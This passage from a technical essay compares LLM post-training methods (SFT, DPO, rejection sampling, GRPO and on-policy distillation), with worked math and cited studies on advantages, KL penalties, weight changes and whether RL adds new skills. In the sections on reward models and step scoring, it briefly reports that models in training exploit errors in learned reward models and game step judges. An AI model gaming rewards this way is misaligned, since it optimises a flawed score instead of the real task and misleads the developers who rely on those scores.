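The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ to turn the unworkable sum over every possible answer into an average, which a few samples from the model are enough to estimate.

Moving the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes answer $y$ more probable. An SFT update on $y$ moves them in the same direction, summing the gradient over the answer's tokens. A policy-gradient update is therefore an SFT update on the model's own answer, multiplied by the reward.

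Estimates from a few samples are noisy, and subtracting a baseline from the scores reduces the noise. Suppose a reward model scores one answer 7 and another 9. If we multiply by the raw scores, both answers become more probable, and the better one pulls ahead only slowly. Subtracting a baseline of 8 changes the multipliers to −1 and +1, which are called advantages. Lambert shows that a baseline does not change the average gradient as long as it does not depend on the answer it is applied to.

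Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF, trains a second network to predict the baseline at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this network is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score.

### GRPO and a worked example

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

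$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

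If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so all eight advantages are zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even if one answer was nearly right and another was gibberish. The same happens when all eight are correct.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
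| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The standard deviation in the last column also affects the size of GRPO's update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update for a prompt equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two average directions, one for the correct answers and one for the wrong ones. An evenly split group therefore has the largest multiplier. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives lopsided groups even less weight. With one correct answer out of eight, the multiplier is 66% of an even split's under GRPO but only 44% under Dr. GRPO.

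Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and they stop pushing the token's probability further once this ratio passes a set limit. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a 10% probability at sampling gets no further upward push from that batch once it reaches 12%, and a token with a 1% probability gets none once it reaches 1.2%. Lambert warns that the limit can hold back rare tokens that begin important reasoning steps.

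GRPO's original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Some later versions average over all the tokens in a batch instead.

### The exploration limit

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ samples contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight has a $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, chance of containing a success. The other 99.2% of groups contribute nothing. With 64 samples the chance is about 6%, and it takes 693 to make a success more likely than not.

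The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers rises quickly as the model's success rate increases from a low level. For groups of eight, *ThinkPrior* (2026) puts it at 34% when the model solves the problem 5% of the time and at 99% when the model solves it half the time.

SFT has no such limit. Jiang and colleagues express SFT as RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ if the sampled answer matches the example exactly, and zero otherwise. An example with a probability of one in a billion would get a reward of a billion, which exactly offsets how rarely the model would sample it. SFT trains on the example directly, whereas RL has to sample it first, and an ordinary reward does not grow as an answer becomes rarer.

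Groups without a signal are common in practice:

- *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training, even with 16 samples per problem, and about 35% were still entirely wrong at the end.
- *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four while training Qwen3.5-9B on school maths problems, and 69% were either all right or all wrong.
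- Bay and Yearick used recorded solve rates for 215,608 maths problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples other prompts in their place. This avoids wasted updates but does not help with problems the model cannot solve. Larger groups help but require more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 samples to give 95% of the signal of an unlimited group, while a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69.

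*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes giving every wrong answer an advantage of −1 and every correct one +1, regardless of the other answers in the group. All-wrong groups then produce an update, and the paper proves that on average this update raises the chance of at least one success in a group. However, the model learns only which answers to avoid from these groups, because they contain no correct answer to reinforce. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training on all-wrong groups could significantly harm a model. In their ablations, most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler algorithm with rewards of +1 and −1 came from ignoring these groups.

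The limit applies to one prompt at one point in training. All prompts share the same weights, so training on easier problems may raise the success rate on a harder one until its groups start to contain correct answers. Developers can also use SFT first to make the behaviour more common.

### Reward models and verifiable rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards. The first was a verifiable reward for correct answers to maths and programming problems. In maths, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could check it. The second was for putting its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit errors in them during large-scale RL, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

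Most requests have no reference answer to check against, so DeepSeek used learned reward models for general prompts when training the final R1 model. It fitted one of them, for helpfulness, to 66,000 pairs of answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model would be less likely to favour long answers. Still, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, because longer use could lead the model to exploit flaws in them.

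A graded score can also make GRPO reinforce a wrong answer, because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose a judge model scores eight failed answers, giving seven of them −0.9 and the other −0.5. The −0.5 answer has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight would get. *CoRPO* (2025) describes this problem. With a right-or-wrong reward, all eight would have had an advantage of zero.

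### Scoring whole answers or single steps

A reward that arrives only at the end of an answer is sparse. If a solution contains nine good steps and then a mistake, every token gets the same negative advantage, including the tokens in the good steps. Over many samples, good steps should still become more likely, because they appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, but this is an inefficient way to find them.

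A process reward model scores each step separately. In *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, +1 and −1, their tokens have advantages of +1, 0 and −1. In that paper's experiments, training with step scores gave better results than training with one score per answer.

DeepSeek nevertheless abandoned process rewards early in the development of R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and that judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. The model being trained can also game a learned judge of steps, and the judge needs retraining. Human labels are expensive, as *UFT* (2025) notes, and can be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a carefully annotated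 set of step judgements.

### The KL penalty and why many recipes drop it

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says the KL penalty in the RLHF objective is meant to limit drift in the model's language, over-optimisation of the reward and forgetting. Over-optimisation matters most with a learned reward model, because its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the text the reward model was trained on. A program that checks a number against an answer key is just as reliable on unfamiliar text.

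*DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Without the penalty, developers do not need to run a reference model during training. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty for R1-Zero, with its weight $\beta$ at 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. It also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift only since the last replacement.

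GRPO does not implement the penalty in the RLHF objective exactly, so these choices do not show that the penalty is useless. Standard RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss. Shah and colleagues show that differentiating this estimate does not give the gradient of KL(policy‖reference), even though the estimate is correct on average. At any given prefix, the average update instead follows the gradient of KL(reference‖policy), in which the two distributions are swapped.

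Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with several versions of the KL penalty. Putting the penalty in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced models that did better on maths and on science questions outside the training data. They also found that a KL penalty can stabilise asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers written by older versions of itself.

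### Rejection sampling as reinforcement learning

In rejection sampling, a developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. This looks like supervised learning, but setting the rewards to 1 and 0 in the policy gradient gives the same update:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i\ \text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

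Wrong answers drop out because their weight is zero, and each correct answer has the weight it would have in SFT. The equivalence is exact only when the answers come from the current model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) takes the comparison one step further and treats ordinary SFT as the case where every answer has a reward of 1 and the dataset stays fixed. *DeepSeekMath* puts the main methods into one formula in a similar way, with differences in where the text comes from and how much weight each answer gets:

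| Method | Source of the answers | Weight on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed examples | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The model at the start, or the current model | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | Usually sampled before training | Positive if preferred, equally negative if rejected |
| GRPO | The current model | The advantage, positive or negative |

The two versions of rejection sampling differ only in whether the training answers come from the starting model or the current one. *DeepSeekMath* compared them on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They performed about equally early in training, when the current model still resembled the starting one, but later the version with fresh answers was clearly better. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did better still.

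Xiong and colleagues found a smaller gap between rejection sampling and GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four samples per problem and averaged its accuracy over three maths benchmarks. The base model scored 23.6%, which rejection sampling raised to 52.3% and GRPO to 56.3%. Rejection sampling reached 56.1% when they added GRPO's probability ratio and clipping. This version also improved faster than GRPO over the first 100 to 200 rounds of training, but GRPO overtook it as this version's answers became less varied. Learning from wrong answers therefore accounted for little of the final accuracy in this experiment, though it may have helped the model to keep exploring.

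### What RL needs in order to work

RL works only if the model already produces the desired behaviour at least sometimes. R1-Zero began with a pass@1 of 15.6% on the problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition, and ended at 77.9%. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success about 93% of the time, so RL had plenty to reinforce on problems of that difficulty. Whether RL can also add skills that the starting model lacked is disputed.

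RL also needs a reward that measures what the developer wants. R1-Zero received rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning inside tags, but not for reasoning that a person could follow. The model learned to solve far more problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, accepting slightly worse performance in return for more readable text.

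## Whether the real difference is between outputs and generation

The claim that only RL changes how a model generates is strongest when it means that only RL trains on the prefixes the model will produce in use. SFT and DPO normally train on answers that already exist, many of them written by people or other models. In RL, the model writes every prefix itself, mistakes included, and the reward depends on the answers those prefixes lead to. A model that tends to name Sydney as the capital of Australia will do so during RL, and training can then make "Sydney, no, Canberra" more likely than "Sydney" and a full stop. A dataset of correct answers contains no prefix in which the model has already made that mistake.

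The difference in prefixes comes from how developers usually run the three methods. Each can train the model on its own text or on text from another source.

### Testing the claim

All three methods adjust the same next-token probabilities, and the gradient for a token does not depend on who wrote the prefix. If a person typed the same answer that a model had sampled, an SFT update on the typed answer and a positive RL update on the sampled one would push the model in the same direction.

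Changing these probabilities also changes which prefixes the model reaches, even when SFT doesn't train on the model's own answers. Suppose a model begins 10% of its maths answers with a first step and gets 80% of those right. It begins the other 90% by stating a result and gets 30% of those right, so its overall accuracy is 35%. If SFT on other people's worked solutions raises the share of answers that begin with a step to 90%, and accuracy for each type of answer stays the same, overall accuracy rises to 75%.

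The other half of the claim, that SFT and DPO act on outputs given a prompt, is equally true of RL. A typical verifiable reward is based on the finished answer, and GRPO gives every token in that answer the same advantage. SFT has a target at every position, so its feedback is usually tied more closely to individual steps of generation than RL's is.

There is also some doubt about how much a language model gains from practising on its own mistakes. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard argument for such practice assumes a learner can recover from its mistakes, but a language model cannot delete a token. It can write "wait" and correct itself, so the argument is stronger for long reasoning than for short answers. Repetition loops are a natural test case because they are sustained by text the model has already written.

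### Two sources instead of two kinds of method

A rival account describes each method by where its text and training signal come from. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, calls these the state source and the signal source, where a state is a prefix. Zhao and colleagues draw much the same distinction in their survey.

| Method | Who writes the text | Where the signal comes from |
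|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | The next token of the example |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model or the current one | A check that keeps the good answers |
| Offline DPO | Other models or the starting model | A choice between two finished answers |
| Online DPO | The current model | A judge's choice between two finished answers |
| RL | The current model | A reward, usually for the finished answer |
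| On-policy distillation | The current model | A teacher's probabilities or continuations |

The SFT and DPO losses can both be applied to text the current model generates, although the original claim treats training on such text as what sets RL apart. In the table, rejection sampling can use the SFT loss this way, and online DPO uses the DPO loss this way.

Zhao and colleagues treat the source of the text as the more basic of the two, because it determines which of the model's failures can appear during training. Nie adds that results also depend on how much feedback each answer receives and how far settings such as the learning rate let the model change. Researchers who compare two methods without matching these factors can't attribute the result to the source of the text alone.

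### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is a useful test of this account because it trains a student model on its own answers, as RL does, but with a signal much like SFT's. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

Suppose the student gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.9. In the version that minimises KL(student‖teacher), a sampled token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. "Sydney" scores ln(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, and "Canberra" scores ln(0.9/0.3), or about +1.1. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* explains that these scores play the role of advantages in RL. If the student writes "Sydney", the teacher also has probabilities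 for what should come next, which may include a correction.

The teacher can even be the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt, a variant called on-policy self-distillation. According to the blog post, the two copies disagree more about style words such as "wait" and "alright" than about mathematical terms, so a large correction may be unimportant. The variant's developers therefore limit the size of the correction at each token.

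Nie tested whether a student has to inherit a bad teacher's faults. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and used TruthfulQA and part of MMLU to measure what the model had retained. The teacher came from a deliberately harsh SFT run, with a high learning rate and five passes over the data.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU (part) |
|---|---|---|---|
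| Base model | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Mild SFT | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |
| Harsh SFT (the teacher) | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Student of the harsh-SFT teacher | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |
| RL | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.442 |

The student scored higher than its teacher on all three tests, although the teacher was its only source of feedback. Nie's explanation is that a teacher can give good local feedback and still perform badly, because it generates bad prefixes and then has to continue from them. A student that receives feedback on prefixes it generated itself learns from the teacher without following it into those bad prefixes.

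In the successful version, the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's prefixes, and the student learned them with the SFT loss. A version that instead matched only the next token's probabilities collapsed to 0.040 on GSM8K. Nie suggests that one token of guidance is too weak for reasoning, but a weak signal would have left the student near the base model's 0.448, so something must have damaged it. The Thinking Machines and Xiaomi results also show that token-by-token distillation can work well in larger models.

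Nie presents the results only as evidence for a hypothesis, because they come from one small model, one training task and a minimal version of RL. The experiment also never varies who writes the prefixes while holding the teacher fixed, since no student learned from whole answers that the harsh-SFT teacher had written from the prompt alone. The student's TruthfulQA and MMLU scores lie between the teacher's and the base model's, as they would if the student had moved part of the way towards its teacher. It beat both only on GSM8K, where it led the base model by 1.8 points. Each GSM8K score would have a standard error of about 1.4 points even if it came from all 1,319 test problems. The best GSM8K score in the table belongs to mild SFT, which trained on text the model did not write.

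The blog post reports a similar experiment on a different task. The model had to fix a bug in a function without changing the rest of the code, and was tested on kinds of bug absent from training. One teacher learned by SFT and another by RL, and each then taught a student by on-policy distillation. The SFT teacher rewrote far too much code, with a normalised edit distance of 0.450, compared with 0.063 for the RL teacher. Their students scored 0.059 and 0.055 respectively, so the SFT teacher's student had almost none of its teacher's main fault.

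On LiveCodeBench, a general programming test, the SFT and RL teachers scored 0.286 and 0.320, and their students scored 0.297 and 0.314. The gap between the students is half the gap between the teachers. On-policy text seems to have reduced the teacher's influence on the students' scores on this test, but not removed it.

### Why sampling helps if it adds no information

In the two-source account, the model's own text matters, but the account doesn't explain why. Swamy and colleagues show why this is puzzling. In RLHF, the human comparisons are the only evidence about what people want. Training a reward model on them can lose some of that evidence but can't add any, and sampling text from the policy can't add any either. DPO learns from the comparisons directly, so it ought to do at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model.

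They turn this argument into theorems. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, and every optimisation reaches its exact optimum, then RLHF and direct training on the preference pairs produce the same policy, whatever the number of comparisons. The version with a reference model, which covers DPO, also requires the policy class to contain the best solution.

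Another of their proofs concerns a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss, its average update is identical to SFT's. Pushing down the model's own samples has no effect on average, because probabilities always add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

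Sampling therefore teaches the model nothing unless the signal treats some samples differently from others.

In practice, online methods tend to perform better than offline ones. Swamy and colleagues cite 2024 comparisons by groups led by Tang, Song, Xu and Tajwar, all of which favoured online training. Some of these comparisons changed the algorithm as well as the data, for example by comparing offline DPO with PPO.

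Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO by training Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. For offline DPO, they used a fixed set of human comparisons. For online DPO, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. They kept the number of updates and all other settings the same.

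With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant across different numbers of human comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human data. Online DPO's advantage is hard to reconcile with the original claim, because both methods used the same loss.

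In the online condition, however, the model wrote the summaries and the reward model replaced people as the judge. Another experiment helps to separate the effects of these two changes. It used an offline dataset made entirely of the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO on this dataset did about as well as a first round of online DPO. Both trained on text from the same model, and replacing GPT-4o's choices with the reward model's made little difference. A further online round, on summaries from the updated model, still brought an improvement. In this experiment, the advantage came with fresh text from the current model. Such text also includes the model's own bad answers as negative examples, and research on forgetting uses a four-way test to separate the effect of these negative examples from that of fresh text.

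### Checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the online advantage:

- Online methods might stay closer to the reference model. But both sides used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained.
- Additional samples might make the optimisation easier, even without new information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed its win rate.
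- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But online training still helped when all the data came from one model.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Their separate reward model did beat DPO's implicit reward at this, but it was also more accurate on familiar answers, which itself needs explaining.

Their preferred explanation is a generation-verification gap: checking an answer is easier than writing one. In their example of a maze, judging a route only requires knowing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model only has to learn the rule for judging, and if that rule is simple, it can be learned from relatively few comparisons. RL then looks for a policy that scores well under that rule, so it searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward.

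DPO still has to solve the problem this second step addresses, because its reward is made of next-token probabilities. These probabilities can score a partial answer correctly only if they reflect how well every possible continuation would turn out. DPO therefore has to learn which token to choose at each point in an answer directly from the comparisons.

Two experiments tested whether the online advantage would disappear if summaries were as easy to write as to judge. In the first, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which should be about as easy to write as to judge. A round of online DPO after offline DPO added at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To judge a summary, the reward model would need to know the reference, and a model that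 knew the reference could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO brought a slight one.

These results fit the explanation, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed set of preference pairs covers much more of what the model might write. That would shrink the advantage of online training even if checking were no easier than writing. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that isn't given the reference summary for a new post is likely to be inaccurate, and training against an inaccurate reward should not help much, whichever explanation is right.

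Under this explanation, the gap should also close once there are enough comparisons. It showed no sign of closing, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to their dataset still being far too small. Even so, they found more support for this explanation than for the others, though they do not rule out that the others contribute. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

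If this is right, online training should help most where answers are long and hard to write but easy to check, as with many programming and maths problems. It should help less where judging an answer takes as much skill as producing it.

### Making behaviour reachable and reweighting it

Where the text comes from also limits what kind of change is likely. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between support expansion, which makes new behaviour reachable, and policy reshaping, which changes how often the model does things that it can already reach. Almost every token has some probability above zero, so they count as reachable only what the model does with at least a minimum frequency $\epsilon$:

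$$\mathcal{E}_\epsilon(\pi) = \{(s, a) : d^{\pi}(s, a) \geq \epsilon\}$$

Here $s$ is a prefix, $a$ is a next token, and $d^{\pi}(s, a)$ is how often the model reaches the prefix and chooses the token, over a given set of prompts. Training expands the support if it adds prefix-token pairs to it. Training reshapes the policy if it mainly shifts probability among pairs that were in the support before and remain there. Zhao and colleagues use "support attrition" to mean the loss of pairs from the support, which is one way to describe forgetting.

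For example, suppose a model starts geometry problems with coordinates 70% of the time, with similar triangles 29.9% and with trigonometry 0.1%, and we set the threshold at 1%. Training that lowers coordinates to 40% and raises similar triangles to 59.9% reshapes the policy. Training that raises trigonometry to 20% expands the support. Training that lowers coordinates to 0.5% causes attrition.

SFT may expand a model's support when the examples are worked solutions that use an unfamiliar method, but examples of a preferred tone mostly reshape the model's behaviour within that support. Zhao and colleagues class offline preference optimisation as mainly reshaping, because both answers in a pair usually resemble things the model can already write. They class online preference optimisation and RL the same way, since both depend on what the model samples. However, RL can expand the support when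 hints or templates lead the model to write solutions that it would almost never produce unaided.

A change to one token can also affect everything that follows it. If a model hardly ever starts a proof by contradiction but can finish one, slightly raising the probability of the opening words makes whole proofs reachable.

Whether RL has expanded the support or reshaped the policy depends on the threshold. If RL raises the rate of trigonometry from 0.5% to 20%, it has expanded the support at a threshold of 1% but only reshaped the policy at 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues present these categories as a way to compare methods and find bottlenecks, and accept that many cases are mixed. The categories can help a developer ask whether the model ever produces the behaviour, but they can't settle whether RL creates new skills, because the answer changes with the definition.

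### Evidence from inside the network

If the methods differed fundamentally, they might change different parts of the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with about 6% to 15% for SFT. DPO, which the paper counted as a form of RL, followed the same pattern, leaving 81.4% of weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

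Other results in the same paper point to the training text as the cause:

| Training | Text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered samples | The model's own | 91.2% |
| SFT on filtered samples, repeated in rounds | The model's own | 69.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | Unlike the model's own | 6.8% |
| DPO in Tülu 3 | Similar to the model's own | 81.4% |
| DPO in Zephyr | Unlike the model's own | 7.7% |

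SFT changed few weights when the training text was close to what the model would write, while DPO changed nearly all of them when the text was not. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made little difference, leaving 68.8% of weights unchanged instead of 69.8%. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training on text close to the model's own output is a main reason so few weights change. However, several of the results come from public models with different training settings, so they don't completely isolate the effect of the text.

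Learning rates are one such setting. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each RL step. Most of the resulting changes disappear in rounding. Developers usually run models in BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical RL learning rate, one step moves it by about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up, but the rounded value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found, in a 30-billion-parameter model, that the sparsity appears only when the weights are converted to BF16.

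SFT usually has a higher learning rate than RL, so more of its weight changes remain after rounding. Part of the difference between SFT and RL may therefore come from step size.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that the sparsity is a surface effect but argue that there is a real difference beneath it. They remeasured the share of unchanged weights with a test suited to BF16 and still found a large gap, with 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged after SFT and 36% to 92% after RL. When they raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. Yet five RL runs from one starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was about 0.58, compared with around 0.43 expected by chance. Rounding alone would not explain why the visible changes overlapped more than expected.

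Zhu and colleagues also looked at which weights changed. A weight matrix can be split into directions, ranked by how much of the matrix each accounts for. SFT mostly changed the weights that contribute most to the top-ranked directions, whereas RL mostly avoided them. When the researchers let RL change only these weights, training went badly. When they let it change only small weights outside this group, training closely followed ordinary RL. This is better evidence than a count of unchanged weights because it comes from an intervention. But the SFT and RL runs again differed in both method and training text, so the comparison doesn't show whether SFT on the model's own samples would change similar weights to RL.

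Studies disagree about which layers RL changes most. Mukherjee and colleagues found its changes spread almost evenly through the network, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the intermediate layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT changes the final layers most and leaves the middle ones fairly stable. It measured weight changes only in the attention parts of each layer, which move information between positions in the text, and did not test RL or DPO.

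In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained one model with SFT and with GRPO on the same maths problems. Both methods made their largest changes to the query and key weights, which control which tokens the model attends to. SFT made larger changes overall and also altered more of the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. The researchers suspected these changes were damaging the model's knowledge, so they froze parts of the network during training. Freezing gave better scores on one benchmark and worse scores on others, so the results were inconclusive.

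The methods group differently when compared by their effect on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified small sets of units whose activity predicts repetition or sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the main directions in which this activity varies, then measured how far training shifted them. The average overlap with the base model's directions, where 1 means no shift, was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Applying DPO after SFT did not move the directions back.

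Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behaviour, while "reward optimization" reweights it. But their controlled experiment tested DPO and no on-policy RL, so it separates SFT from DPO, which the original claim groups together, and provides no direct evidence about on-policy RL. DPO also changed behaviour less in some of these runs. On one behavioural measure, the SFT models trained to be more and less sycophantic scored 0.886 and 0.442, while the corresponding DPO models scored 0.370 and 0.342. DPO may have preserved more of the internal structure in the sycophancy runs partly because it changed behaviour less.

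## Missing skills and skills that do not carry over

A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or may have learned it in a way that stops working when the task changes. For example, a model lacks the skill if it cannot use arithmetic to make 24 from four playing cards. The skill has not carried over if the model succeeds when a jack counts as 10 but fails when the prompt says a jack counts as 11. Researchers disagree about whether RL can create missing skills, and whether skills learned by RL carry over better than those learned by SFT.

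### Whether RL adds ability

RL with verifiable rewards usually raises pass@1, but that alone doesn't show that a model can solve anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore compared base models with their RL-trained versions over many attempts per problem. For maths, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with RL versions that other groups had trained using GRPO and similar algorithms. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but on every benchmark the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

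With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning on GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model gave at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RL-trained model did so for 23 of 25. Programming tasks, where it is nearly impossible to pass a test suite by guessing, showed the same crossover.

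In one run that Yue and colleagues trained, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Less varied answers explain part of the fall, but sampling the RL-trained model at a higher temperature, which restores some variety, did not close the gap with the base model. They conclude that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

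*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly agrees. It took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, then sampled the original model 64 times on each. The original model solved all 29, but it also succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not especially hard for it. The paper also found that another 2,000 training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored format. It attributes most of the effect of short RL to formatting, but allows that longer RL can modestly improve reasoning.

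The best evidence for new skills comes from artificial tasks, because researchers can know everything the model saw in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, then ran RL with a reward only for the correct final answer. The RL-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. RL first made the single steps more reliable, and the model then began to merge them, either collapsing consecutive steps into one or carrying out independent steps together. Performance with rejection sampling improved quickly but levelled off. The merged steps emerged only when pretraining had already organised the simple steps into usable procedures.

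Longer or staged training has also produced large gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) built families of synthetic problems that require unfamiliar strategies, and a model trained with its staged RL solved one family completely. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and reported gains of 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on maths. The higher scores don't rule out that the starting model could have solved the same problems with enough attempts. That model had already learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions, so it was not a plain base model.

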